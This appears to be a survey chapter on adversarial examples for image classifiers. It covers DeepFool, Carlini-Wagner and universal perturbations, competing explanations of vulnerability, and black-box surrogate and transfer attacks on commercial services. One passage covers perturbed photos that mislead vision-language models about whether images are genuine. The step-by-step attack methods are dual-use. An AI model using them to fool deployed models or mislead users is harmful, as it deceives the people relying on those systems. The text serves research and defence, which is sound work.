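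r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

This formula gives the second row of the three-pixel table. DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image, uses the gradient in place of w and moves to the estimated boundary. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each boundary and moves toward the nearest. Finally, it multiplies the total change by 1.02, because an image exactly on the boundary has not yet crossed it. This usually took fewer than three rounds.

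The table gives the average size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, and the time to alter one image.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
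| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

A change of less than 0.3% of the image's norm was enough to fool CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The comparison between DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method. The researchers gave it one ε per network, large enough to fool 90% of images, so many images received a bigger change than necessary. They also measured its changes in L2, although it works in L-infinity. A version of DeepFool adapted to L-infinity still found smaller changes on all four networks where they compared the two, by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.

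DeepFool relies on a local approximation at each step, so the change it finds may not be the smallest one that fools the classifier. The size of that change is an upper limit on the true minimum.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to the slow approach of Szegedy and colleagues and reconsidered each part of it. They wanted an attack strong enough to test proposed defences, particularly one called defensive distillation. Their targeted attack minimizes

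‖r‖ + c · f(x + r),

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i before the softmax function. The L2 version squares the norm. While another class scores higher than the target t, f is positive, and the optimizer keeps changing the image to reduce it. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and the optimizer then minimizes only the size of the change. A larger κ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin.

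The choice of f matters because softmax flattens the gradient. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to small changes. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. No single c can balance the two terms over such a range. They tested seven versions of f on MNIST and found that, for randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy led to changes about a quarter larger than those from the version they adopted.

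The attack keeps pixels in range by writing each new value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizing w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A binary search looks for the smallest c that produces the target label. The comparison of loss functions used 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image.

Gradient descent works poorly on L0 and L-infinity, so each needs its own method. The L0 attack can change any pixel at first. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. The L-infinity attack penalizes only changes above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

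All three versions succeeded on every image in the tests. On MNIST with random targets, the L0 version changed 16 pixels on average, while two variants of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56. The L-infinity version brought only a small gain. On CIFAR-10, the iterated sign method found slightly smaller changes for the easiest targets, despite the paper's claim that its attacks were never worse.

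Targeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, succeeded far more often when they took more than one step. With random target labels, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images, its iterated version on 99% and Carlini and Wagner's new attack on 100%. Carlini and Wagner write that they could produce any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their results support this mainly for untargeted attacks, where the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.004, or about one brightness level. When the target was the least likely class, the largest change averaged 0.01, or about two and a half levels.

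The new attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity methods. But no attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the delay would hardly have deterred an attacker.

### Noise, fooling images and universal perturbations

Adding random noise to an image is far less effective than any of these attacks. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST digits until a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread every one, at an average distortion of 0.058. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5% errors. In another comparison, noise of 1.0 made digits almost unreadable to people, yet the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. The three-pixel example suggests a reason, because if every pixel moves by 0.125 in a random direction, only one of the eight possible combinations brings the score down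 to zero.

*Fooling images* look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. They are not altered versions of existing images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly picks an image, mutates it at random and keeps the result if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image did. The algorithm needs only the network's confidence scores, not its gradients.

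Within 50 generations, each run of the evolutionary algorithm produced unrecognizable images for all ten digits that an MNIST network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Fooling an ImageNet network was harder. When the algorithm mutated individual pixels, the median confidence across 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When small networks generated the images instead, which favours symmetry and repeated shapes, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Some of these images contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

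Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolving images was unnecessary, at least for small ones. Although noise added to a digit rarely changes its label, when they fed pure Gaussian noise to their MNIST maxout network, it gave some digit a probability above one half 98.35% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they added one gradient step to the noise to obtain a chosen class, which worked in 75.3% of attempts on average.

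A fooling image would do little to help someone who wants an altered stop sign to pass as normal, because a person can see that something is wrong. It could still matter where nobody looks at the input. It also tests a different failure from an adversarial example, because none of the network's classes is correct and it should have low confidence in all of them.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a *universal perturbation*, a single change v, no larger than a set limit, that alters the classifier's label for most natural images x, so that C(x + v) ≠ C(x). Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that would do so. The algorithm adds this to v and, if v is then too large, shrinks it back to the limit. It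 goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough images.

The researchers computed the perturbation from 10,000 training images and allowed it to change each pixel by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then added it to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. This changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures count all changed labels, including those of images that the network had already misclassified. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

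Each attack described earlier needs a new computation for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes v once and can then add it to other images, including ones created later, but gives up control over the label. The classifier assigned most altered images to a few dominant classes, although the algorithm that computed v was not designed to favour them.

### Should an attacker keep the change small?

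Biggio and Roli's objection applies most directly to L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0. These methods stop just across the boundary, where rounding, image compression or a slight update to the model might restore the correct label. In the three-pixel example, changing each pixel by 0.126 brings the score to −0.004. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 without detection has no reason to stop at 0.126, since the larger change brings the score to −0.3.

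To test a classifier's security, Biggio and Roli prefer attacks that make it as confident as possible in its error while keeping the change to the image within a limit. Raising the limit step by step shows how accuracy falls. They note that such attacks also transfer better to other models. In support, they cite Carlini and Wagner, whose high-confidence examples defeated defences that had seemed to work against minimal changes. The parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack controls this confidence.

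The objection applies less to sign-based attacks, which already use the whole perturbation they are allowed. Kurakin and his co-authors measured accuracy for perturbation limits from 2 to 128, which is close to the kind of test Biggio and Roli recommend. Minimal attacks are still useful for measurement. If a weak attack fails at some distance, a defender may wrongly conclude that the network is safe there, and only a closer adversarial example will correct the mistake. The DeepFool researchers found that testing with the fast gradient sign method exaggerated how much a network had gained from training on adversarial examples.

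Biggio and Roli are right that the smallest change that fools a classifier doesn't model what an attacker would do. But an attacker may still need a subtle change, depending on whether a person will see the image and how closely they will look.

### The same gradients on vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary text, so a user may post a photograph and ask a chatbot whether it is genuine. If changes to the photograph are too subtle to notice, the user has no reason to suspect that the model has processed it as something else. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that this gives practical importance to attacks that had been mostly of theoretical interest.

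The researchers used ordinary projected gradient descent to bring a model's internal representation of the altered image closer to that of another picture or phrase, rather than to raise the score of a class. They computed the gradients on publicly available image encoders and relied on transfer to attack commercial models whose weights they did not have. The paper names the older algorithm and deliberately adds no new one.

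In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error rate, calling them fake in 37.5% of its answers, and a Gemini model had the highest, at 100%. In another test, the researchers tried to make models mistake ten celebrities for one another in photographs. Four models failed to recognize the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended substitute in only 22% to 54%. It was much easier to cause an error than to cause a specific one, as it had been with the classifiers of 2014.

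Most of these attacks changed each pixel by no more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Images containing prominent text were harder to disguise, presumably because the models could still recognize the text. The researchers raised the limit to 32 for photographs of medicine boxes.

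## Explanations of why such small changes suffice

A tiny change to almost any photograph can make an accurate image classifier label it wrongly, even though such a classifier seems to keep its classes well apart. Researchers have tried to explain this since 2013 and still disagree.

### Rare pockets in input space

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" that are too improbable to reach by adding random noise but lie near every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number.

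In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into an explicit classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right for irrational numbers and wrong for rational ones. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier will almost certainly pass a random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

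Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the network's nonlinearity. They calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input, and these ranged from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. They acknowledged that a large upper bound is consistent with instability but doesn't show that it occurs.

Their own results also fit the pocket theory badly. A digit classifier with no hidden layers has flat boundaries, which can't enclose scattered pockets. Yet one such classifier misread every training digit after an average change of 0.062 per pixel, barely more than a network with two hidden layers needed. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved a digit steadily further in the direction of the gradient's sign and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, suggesting that adversarial examples fill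 broad regions.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose that a classifier's score is w·x, a weighted sum of n pixel values. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by choosing η = ε · sign(w), which is what the fast gradient sign method does for a linear model. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the shift, so that

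w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model's weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01, and each value changes by ε = 1/255, or one brightness level, in the direction that favours the wrong class. The model's score then shifts by εmn = 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. In a two-class logistic model, that is enough to raise the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 95%.

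Random noise that moves every value up or down by 1/255 is just as large, but its contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have the same size, the typical shift is εm√n = 0.01 × 388 / 255 ≈ 0.015, so the aligned change is about 388 times as effective.

The argument applies to deep networks only if they are nearly linear over the distance that the attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues had some reason to think they are. Designers chose units such as max(0, x) and the LSTM because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier, and attacks that take a single gradient step succeed, as the theory predicts. Further evidence came from a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near certain stored points. It still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

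According to the theory, different models make the same mistakes because they all learn roughly the same linear weights from the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then tested them on a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, the figure was 54.3%.

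Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. On Inception v3, targeted attacks succeeded far more often with many small steps than with one large step, which suggests that the curvature of the loss matters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

### A boundary that tilts towards the data

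Tanay and Griffin raised the more basic objection that the original score w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the score grows in proportion to n, as the attacker's shift does, the shift remains the same fraction of the score, and a larger image is no easier to attack.

They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear SVM on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all pixels, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

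The test with enlarged digits is a fair reply to the claim that high dimension alone makes small changes sufficient. It is less decisive about photographs, because enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat the same evidence. If the weights were unrelated to the image, w·x would typically grow only with √n, and the attacker's advantage would increase with image size after all.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker had to shift the right half past grey towards the other colour, which a person would also see as a change of class.

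Their alternative starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin part of the input space. The boundary between two classes has to cross this part in the right place, but its angle elsewhere is largely unconstrained. Suppose all examples of one class lie at (−1, 0) and all examples of the other at (1, 0). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them and lies at a distance of 1 from each. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 also separates them, but its distance from each is only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1. The shortest path from either point across this second boundary runs almost entirely along x₂, a direction in which the data never vary, so the altered point doesn't resemble the other class.

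Tilting a classifier's decision boundary reduces its accuracy only slightly when the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated that, for normally distributed data with a millionth of the usual variance in that direction, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of labels.

Overfitting can tilt the boundary in this way. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* tested this by replacing 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. When an SVM was allowed to get some training images wrong, its weight vector deviated by about 3° from the line joining the two class averages. When it was forced to fit every training image, the deviation was 87°, and barely visible changes fooled it. The paper proposes that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness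 and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 follow-up, conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

The explanation is weakest in its appeal to overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on two separate halves of the MNIST training set and found that some adversarial examples fooled networks trained on either half. Errors caused by quirks of one training sample should not carry over to a network trained on a different one.

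### Distances in high dimensions

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, Ali Shafahi and colleagues, and others developed another group of explanations from 2018 onwards, arguing that no classifier could avoid the problem. Ilyas and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that, for certain distributions of data, any decision boundary must pass close to a large fraction of the inputs.

The underlying mathematics, called concentration of measure, is easiest to see on a sphere. If a classifier errs on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, at least half of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.006 of an error, however the errors are arranged. This distance is so small because the sphere has so many dimensions.

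This argument assumes that data are spread evenly over a sphere, but photographs are not. Ilyas and colleagues also object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets. One of their own networks, trained on adversarial examples, correctly classified 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 70.9% after attacks that changed each image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. A network with standard training scored 95.3% and 0%. Robustness at that distance is therefore not strictly impossible, but a weaker limit on robustness could still exist, because the robust network misclassified 29.1% of the images after the attacks.

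*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests how image size affects vulnerability, using image sets designed to isolate resolution. It reports that real classes are too tightly localized to satisfy the assumptions of the impossibility proofs. Networks were still easier to fool with larger images. On one image set, the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.000043 at 400, a factor of about 15.

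Tanay and Griffin found the opposite with enlarged digits, but their result evidently doesn't extend to deep networks on more realistic images. The 2026 experiments don't show whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real images or something specific to neural networks.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

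"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

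Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now carry the label "deer".
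4. Train a new network from scratch on these seemingly mislabelled images.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images that it has not seen.

The new network classified many ordinary images correctly. It should have learned nothing useful about real deer if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. The researchers chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned each class the next one as its target. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

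| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test, although its scores are lower. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that relies on a cat's visible shape will classify ordinary cats as deer. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 43.7% must come from something in the perturbations that indicates the target class.

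In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by a robust network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way kept 48.2% accuracy under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. Vulnerability thus depended on the data as well as the training method.

### The replies to the mislabelling experiment

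In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the work in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). One problem was leakage, in which a perturbation might add a faint trace of a visible, robust feature of the target class and the new network might learn from that instead. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that leakage accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. It is a much weaker objection to the fixed-rule result, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

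*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised a different suspicion, that the new network merely copies the old one, since the old network's outputs determined all the labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be recovering the old weights. The old network must therefore be passing on features of the data, as they hypothesized.

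In the most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on useful features. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. Their own experiment shows that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out others.

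Later work has questioned how useful and how invisible these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

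Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, found evidence that perturbations contain recognizable content. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 untargeted perturbations, computed using 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the image. Twelve people viewed the averages with their signs reversed and chose among 20 classes. They identified the original subject 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Much of an untargeted attack therefore seems to partly erase what is in the picture. This doesn't contradict the mislabelling experiment, whose targeted attacks had to add evidence for another class.

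*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) looks for a mechanism inside the network. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. With three concepts spaced evenly around a plane, for example, raising one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference. In small artificial networks, the perturbations that gradient attacks found matched the theory's predictions, but this is much harder to check in a full-sized classifier.

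### Two results from 2026

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that networks can be vulnerable before any training. Their theorem covers two-class networks with random, normally distributed weights, so "most" in the title means most random draws of the weights. The number of layers must be fixed, and the layers must not widen too much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the common max(0, x) but allows rounded versions of it.

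For any given input with values no larger than 1 in size, the theorem states that a single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with d, the number of input values. If most values are not close to zero, the step has a length of order

‖x‖ / √d,

where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the input. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

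The proof makes the linearity argument precise. With high probability, the absolute value of the network's score is at most a constant a, and its gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient for that distance shifts the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

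For a 224 × 224 colour image, 1/√d is about 0.26%, close to the relative changes that DeepFool needed to fool CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't confirm that the theorem explains these results, because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified and doesn't cover trained networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied trained networks and asked how large a set of images each one accepts as, say, a cat. They defined this set as all inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for the class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured the effective dimension of the samples as

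(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction and D is the number of input values. The result is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all of them.

The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of a class. Points tend to be close to a set that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d, a random point's expected squared distance from it includes the term (D − d)/6, where D is the full 3,072 dimensions. This term falls from about 510 when d is 10 to 2 when d is 3,060.

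Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had around 250 dimensions. The sampled images looked like a horse or a dog instead of noise in only a few low-dimensional cases.

The two correlations are not fully independent evidence. Each sample begins as random noise, which varies in every direction, so if a small change is enough to make the network confident, the samples will also vary in nearly every direction. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how close the set is to noise. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise closely tracked distances from natural photographs, which makes the measurements relevant to ordinary attacks.

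### Which explanations can be true together

Linearity and non-robust features are compatible explanations. Linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large shift in the score, and non-robust features explain why training gives a network weights in the directions of those changes. Superposition could explain how a network stores such features. The large sets that Salvatore and colleagues measured could result from all three. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that their networks behaved sensibly only on a thin region around the data.

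Boundary tilting is also partly compatible with the features account. Images vary little along the direction of a faint but useful pattern, so a classifier that uses the pattern has to tilt its boundary. The dispute is over whether the tilt reflects real patterns or overfitting. Training on the mislabelled images distinguishes the two, because only real patterns help on new photographs. The results support real patterns for the standard attacks Ilyas and colleagues used, but Nakkiran's examples show that some perturbations exploit only the quirks of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the two kinds of perturbation as distinct and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

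The theorem about random networks limits how much the features account can explain. An untrained network can be vulnerable even though it has learned no patterns and overfitted no data, so neither learned patterns nor overfitting can be necessary for vulnerability in general. They may still determine which perturbations work after training.

A classifier that stayed accurate on a given image set under every perturbation of the relevant size would disprove, for that set, the strict claim that geometry makes robustness impossible. Testing the dimension hypothesis requires a different experiment, because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension. Researchers would have to reduce it directly, without using adversarial examples. If the networks then became robust, that would be good evidence that high dimension is a cause of their vulnerability. If attacks still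 worked just as well, high dimension would look more like a symptom.

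## Attacks through the query interface: transfer between models and model copying

Companies that sell predictions over the web usually keep the model's weights on their own servers, so a customer can't compute the gradients that the attacks on AlexNet used. The customer can still send inputs and read the answers. Researchers found that this access is often enough to fool a model and sometimes enough to copy it.

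### How often adversarial examples transfer

To measure transferability, researchers alter images until a source model misclassifies them, give the same images to a target model and count the target's errors. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of images that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

The first measurements, by Szegedy and colleagues, covered most of that range. They altered MNIST digits to fool each of six classifiers, none of them convolutional, and tested each set on the other five. The table shows some of the results. The linear classifiers differ only in how strongly training penalized large weights.

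| Digits altered to fool | Tested on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, medium penalty | Linear classifier, light penalty | 87.1% |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | Network with two layers of 100 units | 20.3% |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | Network with two layers of 200 units | 6.6% |
| Linear classifier, light penalty | Network with two layers of 100 units | 2% |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | Classifier built on an autoencoder | 2% |

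The highest figure is partly due to the size of the perturbations. Fooling the source model took an average change of 0.1 per pixel, while 0.062 was enough to make the target model misread every digit. Some of the other figures show hardly any transfer. One linear classifier misread 11.7% of the digits altered to fool another, but it also misread 10% of unaltered digits.

Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half caused error rates of only 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The original search had stopped just across the first network's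 decision boundary, and a second network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place.

### Training a surrogate from the target's answers

An attacker who wants to use transfer needs a source model, and training one normally takes thousands of labelled examples. Biggio and colleagues had used their target to label 100 collected files in 2013. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to start with a similar number of images and generate the rest. The attacker sees only the target's labels, without probabilities, and proceeds as follows:

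1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record its label.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Create a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.
6. After several rounds, make adversarial examples against the surrogate and send them to the target.

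In step 5, called Jacobian-based augmentation, the new image is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)),

where y is the label the target gave to x, and F_y is the surrogate's output for that label. (The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs.) With λ = 0.1, each pixel moves by a tenth of the brightness range in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest. The target's answers there tell the attacker most about where the surrogate is wrong. The researchers first tried choosing queries with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble the images the target was built for.

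Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the researchers let the set double for three rounds, then made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round. Six rounds then take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. They also periodically reversed the sign of λ, which made the surrogate match the target more closely.

The first commercial target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. For one seed set, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad. After 6,400 labels, the surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered to fool the surrogate. A seed set of 150 MNIST test images produced a surrogate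 with 81.20% accuracy and raised the success rate to 84.24%.

The same attack worked on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. The last two rows use the procedure that needs fewer queries.

| Queries | Type of surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
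| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |

These were easy conditions for an attacker. The researchers had trained all three targets in their own accounts, any wrong digit counted as a success, and each pixel could change by 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which is particularly easy to fool. On a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained themselves, 64% to 69% of altered images transferred under the same pixel limit.

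Papernot and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's design matters little, but their figures support this only for large perturbations. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, transfer ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs, and the highest rate came from a copy of the target's own design. A surrogate also helps the attacker because its gradients remain usable even if a defence such as defensive distillation has flattened the target's.

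### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer between five ImageNet networks: GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three versions of ResNet, a very deep convolutional design from 2015. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and gave each a target label very different from its subject. They made adversarial images using either one network or four at once, and always tested them on a network they had not used to make them.

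| Attacker's goal | Images made using one network | Images made using four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61% to 95% | 94% to 100% |
| The target label | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |

To attack four networks together, they minimized

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the target label, d is the distance from the original image, and the weights α are all one quarter. An image that fools several networks is less likely to depend on features specific to one. The images transferred best to the ResNets, but the four source networks for each ResNet always included the other two ResNet versions. When GoogLeNet was the target network, only 11% of images produced the intended label.

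The perturbations were large, typically changing each pixel value by about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale for images made using one network, and by about 30 for targeted images made using four. Changes below 2 fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues investigated why targeted attacks transfer so badly by mapping the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline in every network, so a change that moved the image outside one network's region usually moved it outside the others' too. Further out, the wrong labels differed between networks. The map covered a flat slice through the space of possible images, and no network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on it. An attack that follows a single gradient direction will therefore seldom produce the attacker's chosen label.

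The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. At least for ImageNet, this contradicts the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that models share errors because they learn similar weights. The gradients may still be related, however. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so a cosine near zero can be well above chance.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and model they did not know. They did not query the service to train a surrogate. Of the targeted images made using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real subject, and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the matches by eye because Clarifai did not use ImageNet's labels.

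Targeted transfer has improved greatly since then, but mainly against undefended models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets included convolutional networks, vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches) and five defences.

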